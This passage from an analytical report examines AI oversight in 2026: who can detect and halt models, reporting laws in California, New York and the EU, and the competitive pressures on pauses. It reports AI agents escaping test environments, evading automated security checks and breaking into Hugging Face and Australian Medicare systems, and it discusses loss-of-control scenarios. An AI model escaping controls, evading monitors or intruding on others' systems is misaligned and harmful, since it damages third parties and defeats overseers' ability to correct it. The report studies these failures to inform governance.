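| Count them separately | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Count them all as detection failures | 8 | – | 1 |
| Count them all as response failures | 2 | – | 7 |
| Count misjudged signals as detection failures, and signals that stayed with one team as response failures | 7 | – | 2 |

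The same nine failures can make either detection or response look like the overwhelmingly weaker stage, depending on where the line between them is drawn. The last row roughly follows the division between diagnosis and action, except that the late May sighting moves to response because it looks mainly like a failure to pass on information. The choice of dividing line matters more than the disputed classifications. If the advice of 27 June and the GPT-4o release both count as response failures from the start, the first row changes to two, four and three.

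The totals don't measure how common each kind of failure is. Eight of the nine occurred at OpenAI, which has published unusually detailed accounts of its mistakes, and all three cases became public because something went wrong. Cases in which staff understood an odd signal and quietly stopped a test would rarely become public.

The choice of category affects which repairs look sensible. A reader who counts the alert of 27 June as a detection failure might recommend more monitoring, although the monitoring tool had worked. A reader who counts the misjudgement of 5 July as a response failure might recommend stronger powers to intervene, although responders took the service offline within a day. In both cases OpenAI needed a rule that sent unexplained agent behaviour to someone who could interpret it, and kept the tests closed until that person had explained it.

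## Who has the power and the time to act

OpenAI could have closed the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in on any day from late May. Almost no one outside the company could have done so, even if they had known exactly what the agents were doing. The table shows what the main oversight layers could do in December 2026, regardless of whether they would have done it.

| Layer | What it can see | What it can stop |
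|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own models, logs, training runs and test results | Training, internal use and release, but not copies that have left its control |
| Contracted evaluator | Whatever its contract covers | Only tests that it hosts itself |
| UK AI Security Institute | Models that developers agree to share | Nothing |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Models that developers agree to share | Nothing |
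| EU AI Office | Documents and models it can demand from providers, plus complaints and whistleblowers' reports | Supply of a model in the EU, through requests backed by fines |
| California | Incident reports, published safety frameworks and confidential summaries of internal risks | Nothing directly, but its attorney general can sue for penalties |
| New York (from 1 January 2027) | Much the same as California, plus a register of developers | Nothing directly, but its attorney general can sue for penalties |
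| Federal Trade Commission | Documents and testimony it can demand from companies | Unfair or deceptive business practices, by its own order or through a court |
| Courts | Evidence that the parties produce | Almost any activity, if someone brings a case and proves legal grounds |

The British and American institutes are technical bodies, not regulators. They test models by agreement with developers and can't demand access to a model or block its release. Mehta concedes that the American centre can't require incident reports either.

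The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the broadest powers of any specialist AI body in the table. It gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, and on 29 August it sent developers its first formal requests for information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a misleading answer can lead to a fine, and the office can evaluate the model itself if the answers are insufficient. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can then ask the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Engineers and contractors can also report problems anonymously through a secure inbox, so the office doesn't rely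 only on what managers choose to send.

American states have weaker powers. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. It sets no particular standards for these disclosures, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek. The law defines a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. The law doesn't let the state halt a model, and it doesn't require developers to keep the technical ability to shut one down. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft noted that the draft also lacked this shutdown requirement, unlike a previous bill, SB 1047.

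The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. Operating without one costs $1,000 a day. This resembles a licensing system more closely, but the law doesn't provide for refusing a statement because a model is dangerous. The items it lists for the statement are names, addresses, owners and contact details.

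In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission reached a settlement that required Everalbum, which ran a photo app, to delete facial recognition models it had built from users' pictures. But that case concerned past conduct towards consumers, and the agency would find it harder to show that an unreleased model involved an unfair or deceptive practice.

Courts have broad power to order people and companies to stop doing something, but only if somebody brings a case. The two state laws do little to help anyone bring one. California's law lets employees who report dangers ask a court for an order protecting them from retaliation, but it has no similar procedure for stopping the danger they reported. New York's law creates no right for private citizens to sue.

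### Models used only inside the company

One hypothesis about AI oversight is that many bodies can detect a hazard, but few can halt a model before release and even fewer can halt one that a company uses only internally. The table largely supports the claim about halting. Four of the nine layers have some power over a release: the developer, the AI Office, the Federal Trade Commission and the courts. For an internal model, the AI Office's power is doubtful and the Federal Trade Commission's is untested. That leaves the developer and the courts, and a court can't act until someone outside the company knows enough to sue.

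In practice, then, if the developer fails to stop an internal model, usually no one else can. However, a cloud company that rents computers to the developer could cut off access, although its contract might not allow that, and some developers own their data centres. A national government might also try to use emergency or national security powers, which none of the bodies in the table holds.

The hypothesis is too optimistic about detection. Outsiders can test a model and see how it affects users after its release, but before then most of them see only what the developer shows them. California requires developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. New York will require the same from January 2027. In either state, the developer writes both the assessment and the summary. About seven weeks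 passed between OpenAI's first sighting of the escaped agents and the end of the attack on Hugging Face, so the whole episode could have fallen between two summaries.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reviewed public information on 24 countries up to the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30% of them (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for controlling deployment, and fewer than 30% had such arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. A country could also have powers that it hasn't made public.

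### Laws that share a gap

Adding a second regulator helps less if its law has the same gap as the first regulator's. California and New York define a "critical safety incident" in almost the same words, and an incident must fit one of four descriptions:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, where "catastrophic" means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or of doing more than $1 billion in damage
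- developers or users lose control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The invented server agent from the opening example would probably not qualify under either law. Its copies escape the shutdown command, but they injure nobody and don't clearly deceive anyone.

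*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Wiley, 2026) explains that the amendment Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026 deliberately brought New York's law closer to California's, including some key definitions. Developers benefit from having one definition to follow, but an incident too mild to count under one state's law is also too mild under the other's. Both states may also let developers comply by following an equivalent federal reporting rule, if one exists. A gap in that rule would then affect both states at once, although the states may accept only a rule at least as strict as their own.

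The Hugging Face break-in is a borderline case under California's law, which was already in force. Nobody died, and nobody has reported damage close to $1 billion. Only the fourth description could apply. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, METR and Redwood Research found that the agents evaded automated security checks at both companies. The test was designed to elicit hacking, not the deception of OpenAI, so the exception for tests may not apply. OpenAI could still argue that avoiding a scanner isn't deception, or that the risk of catastrophe was no higher than before.

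### Whether EU reporting rules covered the break-in

California's law clearly covers internal models but sets a high threshold for harm. The EU's reporting duty may not cover internal models. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", but The Next Web points out that this duty begins when a model goes on the market. OpenAI says the main model behind the intrusion was an internal research model that was never put on the market.

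The Act also largely exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Testing in real-world conditions is not exempt, but the Act defines this as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. That definition doesn't fit the agents' accidental escape into the real world very well. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, a German news report, says that specialists therefore think the Act doesn't apply. It also reports a Commission official's opposing view, from Euronews, that the Act can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market.

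Legal commentators disagree too. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, says the law may not have required OpenAI's report. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. OpenAI calls the internal model the primary driver, which suggests that other models were involved, and if one of them was already on the EU market, OpenAI may have owed a report about that model. This reasoning wouldn't apply to a developer whose escaped agents all ran on an unreleased model.

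In The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, an official says that both companies informed the Commission of their incidents before these became public. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI filed no formal report on a later incident, known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv adds that the law is unclear about how serious an incident must be before companies must report it.

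The AI Office learned of all these incidents, at least partly because developers chose to talk to it. This is some evidence that the legal gap hasn't yet kept the office uninformed, although this record wouldn't include an incident that nobody mentioned to it. The gap would matter most if a developer preferred not to disclose an incident. It could also matter later if the office wanted to order a change and the developer disputed whether the Act covered the model. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic as the first real test of that question.

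### When a response needs several capabilities

A body with the legal power to stop a model may still be unable to use that power. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud servers. Somebody has to detect the copies, and an agency has to take charge. That agency needs legal powers to get information from cloud companies and to order a shutdown. If it could only order a shutdown, it wouldn't know which servers to shut down.

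Mengesha and colleagues tried to work out how many such capabilities different crises would require. They chose four kinds of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each kind, they picked three features that a scenario either has or lacks and looked for scenarios covering every combination. For loss of control, the features were whether a few actors or many hold the AI capability, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has begun to improve itself. This let them consider a range of crises without guessing which was most likely.

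They then listed 65 capabilities that a government might need, each pairing an action with a target, such as containing a deployed model. For each capability and scenario, they asked whether the scenario called for the capability, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They also rated how much it would help and how much harm it might do.

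The raters considered up to 12 of the 13 capabilities indispensable in some loss-of-control scenarios, but far fewer in biological scenarios. They also judged that governments would generally have to prepare all but one of the 13 in advance, and that existing institutions were less able to improvise a response to loss of control than to a cyberattack.

This was a pilot, and Mengesha and colleagues warn that the numbers are illustrative. They rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and relied on their own judgement instead of a panel of experts. The figure of 12 is a maximum, not a typical value. Their definition may also raise the count, because a capability counts as indispensable if the response would fail without other measures that depend on it, so one chain of dependent steps can add several items. But some of the 52 unrated capabilities may also be indispensable.

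Even if the true number is lower, a response that needs many capabilities at once is less likely to be ready than any one of them. Suppose it needs 12, and each is ready 90% of the time, independently of the others. All 12 are ready only about 28% of the time (0.9¹²). For the whole response to be ready 90% of the time, each capability would have to be ready about 99.1% of the time.

When a response needs every one of its capabilities, correlated failures make it more reliable, which is the opposite of their effect on backup layers. If 12 necessary capabilities are each ready 90% of the time, the response is ready 28% of the time when they fail independently, but 90% of the time when they always fail together. A government might therefore do better to put its whole AI response in one well-run agency than to spread the same steps over 12 separate agencies, provided that another body could take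 over if the agency failed.

### Fitting the response into the window

A response is timely if three periods together fit inside the response window:

detection time + decision time + action time ≤ response window

Detection time runs from the first usable signal until a layer registers it. Decision time covers working out what the signal means, passing it to the right person and deciding what to do. Action time is how long the decision takes to carry out.

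The periods have to be added together because a response can be too late even if no single step looks slow. Suppose the window is ten days and each of three steps takes four. The response arrives two days late. Saving two days at any step would fix this, so blaming detection or response alone would be misleading.

Reporting deadlines limit only part of this total, because they count only from when the developer learns of an incident. The Commission's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) sets more specific deadlines than the AI Act.

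| Rule | When the clock starts | Deadline | If there is an imminent danger to life |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days | 24 hours |
| New York | The developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that the incident happened | 72 hours | 24 hours |
| EU AI Act | Not specified | "Without undue delay" | No separate deadline |
| EU code of practice | The developer learns that its model was involved | 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, and 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline |

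At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on 41 production servers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. The Next Web reports that much of this took 13 hours. If OpenAI had noticed the moment it began but waited until the legal deadline to report it, the report would have arrived 59 hours after those 13 hours ended under New York's 72-hour deadline, and more than two weeks after they ended under California's 15-day deadline. With a 24-hour deadline, the report could still have arrived 11 hours after they ended.

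This isn't necessarily a flaw in the laws, because their main purpose is to keep governments informed, and a report that comes too late for one incident may help prevent the next. The developer can also act without waiting for the government. OpenAI's planned rules give its staff one hour to raise and check an alert, which would leave 12 of the 13 hours for shutting the system down. No outside body in the table has a procedure nearly as fast.

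The narrow definition of an incident may be a bigger problem than the reporting deadlines. The sightings in late May came about six weeks before the break-in, so even a report 15 days later would have left a regulator about a month to act. But no law clearly required a report, because nothing serious enough had happened yet. In California and New York, three of the four kinds of reportable incident require harm that has already happened, so those reports come too late to prevent it. A duty to report near misses would alert regulators earlier, but it would also send them many reports of harmless events.

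Regulators also need time to act after they learn of an incident. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role in the break-in on 21 July, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 29 August, 39 days later. Part of the delay arose because the office had no enforcement powers until 2 August. At the time of Hardwareluxx's report, the Commission was still gathering information about the incidents and had found no breach of the Act. Requests for information, an evaluation and a request to withdraw a model normally happen in sequence, so the process could easily take months. That might be fast enough to deal with a flaw in a product that stays on sale for a year, but it would be too slow to help during a break-in.

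Deciding in advance can shorten the middle period. Mengesha and colleagues describe "if-then commitments", in which a developer or government agrees that a named body will take a particular measure if a model reaches a certain threshold. Most of the argument then happens before the window opens. People may still disagree about whether a model has reached the threshold, so some decision time remains.

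### The Medicare access

A case in Australia shows how long the first two periods can be. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to systems of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of the access in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) and The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) give this timeline.

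The 84 days combine a detection delay, from 18 June until OpenAI found out, and a notification delay, from then until OpenAI told the government. The timeline gives only the month in which OpenAI found out, so the length of each delay can only be estimated as a range.

| If OpenAI became aware on | Detection delay | Notification delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August | 44 days | 40 days |
| 15 August | 58 days | 26 days |
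| 31 August | 74 days | 10 days |

The detection delay was the longer of the two whichever day in August is right, making up 52% to 88% of the total. If OpenAI had told the government as soon as it knew, the government would still have waited at least 44 days.

OpenAI had a detection failure during the first period. If it already understood what had happened during the second, that was an escalation failure, because the government was better placed to protect Medicare's systems and patients. OpenAI may have spent some of the second period confirming which systems the agent had entered. Even so, an early warning that it later had to correct might have been more useful than a complete account in September.

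The time available to respond depends on what could still be stopped. If the agent entered only once, then after 18 June it was too late to prevent the access. The government could still have checked what the agent had seen and closed the opening before anyone else used it, and it may have had weeks or months to do so.

The American deadlines didn't apply to this notice. If New York's 72-hour deadline had applied, the Australian government would have heard between 47 and 77 days after the access. California's 15-day deadline would have led to an earlier notice only if OpenAI knew before 26 August, since it actually gave notice on 10 September.

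## Why those able to act hold back together

Lack of authority or time often affects one body but not another. A developer, for instance, can still close a test within the hour when the regulator is slow. Lack of will is more likely to be shared, because the same reason not to act can apply to everyone. Four such reasons could affect AI oversight: developers fear losing ground to rivals, several agencies answer to the same politicians, governments and evaluators depend on the industry, and each body may expect another to step in. If these reasons are strong, the response beta is high and extra responders add little.

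### Two developers and one hazard

Suppose two developers find the same dangerous flaw in their newest models. Each can pause training or continue. The table gives invented payoffs for one developer, and the other's are the same.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 3 | 0 |
| Continue | 2 | 1 |

Both companies do best if they both pause, because they avoid an accident and neither falls behind. Pausing alone is the worst outcome for either company, since its rival wins the customers and may cause the accident anyway.

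Suppose a developer thinks its rival will pause with probability *p*. On average, pausing is then worth 3*p* and continuing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Pausing is therefore better only if *p* is above one half.

A developer that puts the chance at 45% will therefore continue, and one that puts it at 55% will pause, although the flaw is equally dangerous to both. Developers who follow the same news will probably form similar opinions of each other, so they tend to pause together or continue together. If two developers pause for the same half of all hazards, neither acts on the other half. If each still paused for half but decided independently, neither would act on a quarter of all hazards.

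A joint pause is harder to achieve with more companies. With five developers, if pausing benefits a developer only when all four rivals join, each rival must be about 84% likely to pause for there to be a 50% chance that all four do (0.84⁴ ≈ 0.5), assuming they decide independently.

The result also depends on the payoff for continuing alone. If it were 4 instead of 2, continuing would be worth 1 + 3*p*, which is always more than the 3*p* from pausing. Reassurance about the rival would then make no difference, and pausing would be worthwhile only with something like a fine larger than 1 for continuing. Much of the disagreement about voluntary promises is over whether the real situation is closer to the first version, where a believable promise can be enough, or the second, which needs enforcement.

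### Competition and the pauses of 2026

Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026, Semafor reported that the company had dropped this promise and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

The new condition makes sense in the example because a company with a long lead loses little by pausing alone. If the payoff from pausing alone rose from 0 to 1, pausing would be worth 1 + 2*p*, which is never less than the 1 + *p* from continuing. But long leads are rare. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that America's leading developers are seldom more than a few months apart.

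The change also affects what rivals can expect. A rival that believed the old promise could count on Anthropic to stop. In the first version of the example, that is enough to make stopping worthwhile for the rival too. In the second, the rival would have taken advantage of the promise.

OpenAI has described the same pressure. It paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 and later cited the competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Both companies have an interest in this explanation because it makes their haste look less like a choice. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, disagrees and believes developers already have strong incentives to make their systems safe, The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* reports. He said Meta had delayed its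 Muse agent over safety concerns without demanding that its rivals do the same.

OpenAI also stopped work more than once without any public promise from its rivals. According to The Indian Express, it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that the September pause followed an incident in which an internal model got around safeguards and reached the internet. Later that month, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October release, after internal safety tests. The company also put off its stock market listing until 2027, citing safety, according to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026).

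Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its general abilities. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and related work, and that more than 100 others are following. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) points out that the company continued smaller research projects, which recover some, but not all, of the lost time.

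These pauses don't fit the example as it stands, but an incident may change the payoffs. A developer whose agents have just attacked another company risks lawsuits, investigations and a second attack if it continues. If those risks lower each payoff for continuing by more than 1, pausing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. An agreement to pause is a less likely explanation. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* reports that OpenAI had talked to Anthropic and Google about pausing, but no agreement between them is public.

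The rival should then pause too, because it can see that it won't be alone. Google doesn't seem to have paused. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a mocking article that may not be the most careful source, counts four new Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic and OpenAI also kept releasing advanced models, and the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that two of Anthropic's came out in November. Perhaps some developers gain more by continuing alone than by pausing together, or perhaps they thought OpenAI's pause was too short to matter.

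### Agencies with the same political leadership

A single politician can give several government agencies the same reason to hold back. In the US, the body that handles export controls and the body that evaluates AI models both belong to the Department of Commerce. President Trump has called talk of AI's risks to humanity a "hoax", according to the Los Angeles Times. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president would rather work with AI companies than regulate them. An official at either body who wanted a harder line would probably have to persuade the same superiors.

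The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September, follows that preference. The companies agreed to monitor their models, set up internal teams to check the monitoring, hire outside auditors and have a board committee oversee this work. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) stresses that the accord is voluntary and contrasts it with a presidential order from June, which created a scheme, also voluntary, for the government to examine models before release. Days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI. Coordination helps when a response needs many steps from several agencies, but it also means that one decision not to respond can apply to all of them.

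The pattern is weaker outside the administration. More than 15 states, including Republican-led Alabama and Montana and Democratic-led California, opened investigations into OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, according to WYSO. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, opened his own investigation. Even within the federal government, the Federal Trade Commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, Reuters reported in September 2026.

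State officials answer to different voters, so they are useful additional responders if Congress leaves them their powers. Supporters of "preemption" want a federal law that prevents states from making their own AI rules. Amodei, quoted by thezvi in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, opposes this for most safety rules and argues that federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed. Broad preemption would leave more of the response to one group of politicians, though that group will become more mixed in January 2027, when Democrats take control of Congress.

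### Dependence on the industry

Agencies with different leaders may still all hesitate to act if they worry about hurting the same companies. The Los Angeles Times describes AI as a major driver of recent American growth and says that Trump's deals with technology firms have tied the economy more closely to them. Halting a leading model could eliminate jobs and reduce tax revenue and savings. A careful regulator ought to consider these harms, so it is difficult to tell whether an agency is holding back out of prudence or because it depends on the companies' success.

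Investors' reactions give a small hint of how large such costs might be. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, according to UA.News. Eleven days later it announced the six-week training delay, and The Business Times reports that its shares were up more than 10% that day. The shares were recovering from a fall the week before, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay, but it does suggest that they didn't regard it as a disaster. They might have reacted much worse to a government order with no end date.

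Outside evaluators depend on developers more directly. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, told the Los Angeles Times that the companies want to set their own auditing criteria and choose who grades them. The accord does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. If a few developers provide most of the work and access, several evaluators could have reason to soften their reports. Evaluators can't halt a model themselves, but a softer report gives a regulator less reason to halt it.

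### Leaving it to someone else

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that adding guards can make nuclear sites less secure, partly because guards who know others are on duty may become less careful.

Suppose a single regulator fails to act on 10% of recognised hazards. If a second regulator receives the same powers and both relax until each fails independently on 40%, both fail on 16%, which is worse than having one regulator. Two regulators do as well as one if each fails on about 32% (0.32² ≈ 0.1), and three do as well if each fails on about 46%. Regulators can therefore slacken considerably before adding backups does harm, provided that their failures stay independent.

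A developer in a race has more reason to pause if it expects its rival to pause, but a regulator has less reason to act if it expects another regulator to act. So developers need evidence that others will stop with them, while regulators need to know which of them is responsible and when a backup should take over.

There is less evidence for this cause than for competition. The accord makes each company responsible for its own technology, Amodei says that only law can make all companies comply, and OpenAI representatives say they need independent auditors if the government won't regulate. Everyone has named somebody else who ought to do more, which is compatible with Sagan's argument, but asking for help doesn't show that anyone has done less while waiting for it.

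### Whether an incident brings everyone out at once

Competition can make several bodies do nothing together, and a conspicuous incident can make them all act together. These two effects don't cancel out under the usual measure of correlation.

Suppose two bodies act on the same 10% of hazards, the ones that make headlines, and both fail to act on the other 90%. If they acted independently at the same rates, both would fail to act on 81% of hazards and both would act on 1%. Joint inaction and joint action are therefore each nine percentage points more common than chance would predict, and these two excesses are always equal for a pair of bodies with the same failure rate. Acting together after headlines is thus part of the correlation, even though neither body acts on 90% of hazards.

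The share of hazards that arise while people are still alert after an incident matters more. If hazards arise at a steady rate, and a serious incident every two years keeps everybody alert for three months, an eighth of the hazards arise in those months, after the incident has already done its harm.

The Hugging Face attack did make a difference. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, said such "warning shots" had made agreements between American developers more realistic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down: the attack and AI's growing role in building its successors. He wrote that every leading developer should behave as if the attack had happened to them. He also promised to give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise that day.

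But the attack did not cause all of this. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) shows that Amodei was already asking for mandatory testing in June, a month before the attack. The state investigations were into OpenAI, so they put less pressure on its competitors. At least three large developers delayed something in 2026, but at different times and by different amounts, and two of them kept releasing other models. The incident seems to have pushed many organizations in the same direction, but not at the same time or to the same extent. Competition affects every large developer and doesn't fade after a few months, so it is probably the stronger influence, although one year and one major incident are limited evidence.

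### When holding back is sound judgement

If the evidence for a hazard is weak, sensible people at several bodies may all decide to wait, and they may all be right. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, takes this view of the larger fears about AI. According to *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025), he believes that the dire predictions were wrong, AI is improving gradually and competition is producing useful inventions. Sacks also accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of "regulatory capture", which means shaping rules to protect a company from its competitors.

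Others make the second charge without rejecting all the fears. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told the Los Angeles Times that the leading companies are using safety to keep competitors out of their market. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues in the Freedom Bunker article that large firms can afford the lawyers that new rules require, and would end up writing the rules too.

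Albergotti replies that Clark and Amodei are sincere. He is probably right, but their motives don't settle whether the hazard is real. A better reply to Sacks is that OpenAI's agents have attacked another company since he made the accusation in October 2025. The attack is new evidence, regardless of who stands to profit from talking about it. It doesn't prove that AI could threaten humanity, but it is enough to justify stopping the test that produced it.

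Whether rules would entrench large firms depends on the rule. Audits and resident evaluators cost a small company proportionately more, but a waiting period for models much more capable than earlier ones slows the leader most and gives others time to catch up. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) shares Sacks's distrust of AI executives but draws the opposite conclusion, that society should stop letting them decide. Some critics think the executives are asking for too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

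A rough calculation can show when holding back from a pause is justified. Suppose a pause costs a developer $1 billion and would certainly prevent a potential harm of $100 billion. If the harm is less than 1% likely, the pause costs more than it saves on average, and a regulator that orders one for every weak warning creates the false-alarm problem described earlier. But if the developer would have to pay for only a tenth of the harm, pausing is in its own interest only when the harm is more than 10% likely. Between 1% and 10%, the developer benefits from continuing even though the public would be better off if it paused. Developers with similar costs have the same incentive, so they will all hold back.

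Making developers pay for more of the harm would narrow that range. Amodei wants existing liability law to stay in force alongside any new regulation, so a company that follows the rules but doesn't take reasonable care would still have to pay. But no company could pay for the worst outcomes, so liability can't eliminate the range.

### Deciding in advance

Several of these pressures are strongest at the moment of decision, when a release date is near and everyone knows who is ahead. If-then commitments, mentioned earlier as a way to save time, also avoid some of these pressures. A promise to pause is easier to make in advance, because nobody yet knows whose product it will delay. If the promise is public and believable, each developer in the two-developer example can also know whether the other will pause, which decides the outcome.

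Existing commitments are often vague and poorly justified. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compares them to early versions of a product. He thinks companies should try them, notice the problems and revise them, since a mature science of AI risk could take decades, and he suggests judging companies partly by how often they revise. By that standard, Anthropic's policy change in February could count as progress. A critic would fear that the company was instead removing a promise as it became burdensome, which is also possible. To tell which, an outsider would need to know whether Anthropic had learned something about the hazard or only about its competitors, and a condition about competitors' positions suggests the latter.

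On 30 November 2026, the heads of both leading companies asked for commitments that would bind others as well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, resident evaluators, a waiting period and safety standards that rise with a model's capability. Mynavi News explains that the authorities could block training and internal use as well as release. This would give a second body the power to stop an internal model, which at present usually only the developer can do.

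The waiting period would last 60 to 90 days. During that time, a developer couldn't use a much more capable new model to improve the next generation, and an agency could extend the wait. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Amodei compares waiting to a reactor's control rod. The comparison fits in one respect, because nobody has to prove that a model is dangerous before the wait begins. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself, with an exception for safety research.

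In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. This is a considerable change from the earlier *governance of superintelligence*, in which Altman, Brockman and Sutskever called it "unintuitively risky and difficult" to stop the creation of superintelligence. According to A News, the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model, and would be defined partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and a lower number means better prediction. A number leaves less room for argument than a word like "dangerous", but developers would have to test their models on the same unseen text, and good prediction isn't itself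 a hazard.

| Measure | Settled in advance | Still to decide at the time | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy since February | No pause without a significant lead | Whether the lead is significant | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's trial wait | 14 days without capability research | Whether the model advances the frontier | Anthropic |
| Amodei's proposed legal wait | 60 to 90 days | Whether the gain is large enough, and whether to extend the wait | Congress |
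| OpenAI's proposed limits | Better monitoring before each threshold | Where the thresholds lie, and whether monitoring is good enough | Not settled |
| White House accord | Controls, audits and board oversight | Whether to stop anything at all | Each company, for itself |

All of these measures still leave room for judgement. A developer under pressure could decide that its new model is too small an improvement to trigger a waiting period. It could also follow the wording of a rule but ignore its purpose. Thezvi claims that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and kept another as its real policy, and that developers have not given evaluators all the access they promised. He therefore doubts that audits will have much effect unless someone can act on a bad result.

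A legal duty is harder to drop than a company policy, but Congress could still repeal a waiting period, or an agency could decline to enforce it, for any of the reasons that make bodies hold back now. Le Pogam calls the regulator the plan's "single point of failure". That description fits an unjustified order to halt, which only a court could overturn, better than it fits a hazard the regulator misses or ignores, because in that case the developer could still stop its own model.

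The accord's text says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Until Congress does so, each developer decides for itself whether it has waited long enough. Anthropic says it will delay pretraining again if its safety and security work isn't good enough by January.

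## What the records of other fields show

The AI incidents of 2026 cover one year and a handful of companies. Banking, public health and famine relief have longer records of several overseers failing to address the same hazard, and official inquiries have examined many of the worst cases. Scholars of war and diplomacy have argued for decades about whether disasters happen because nobody saw them coming or because the people who did see them coming did not act.

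### The warning-response problem

In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts argued that leaders cause most major intelligence failures. Analysts usually detect the relevant facts, but leaders often dismiss correct estimates. He doubted that reorganising the agencies would help much, because the evidence is ambiguous and leaders have little time to weigh it.

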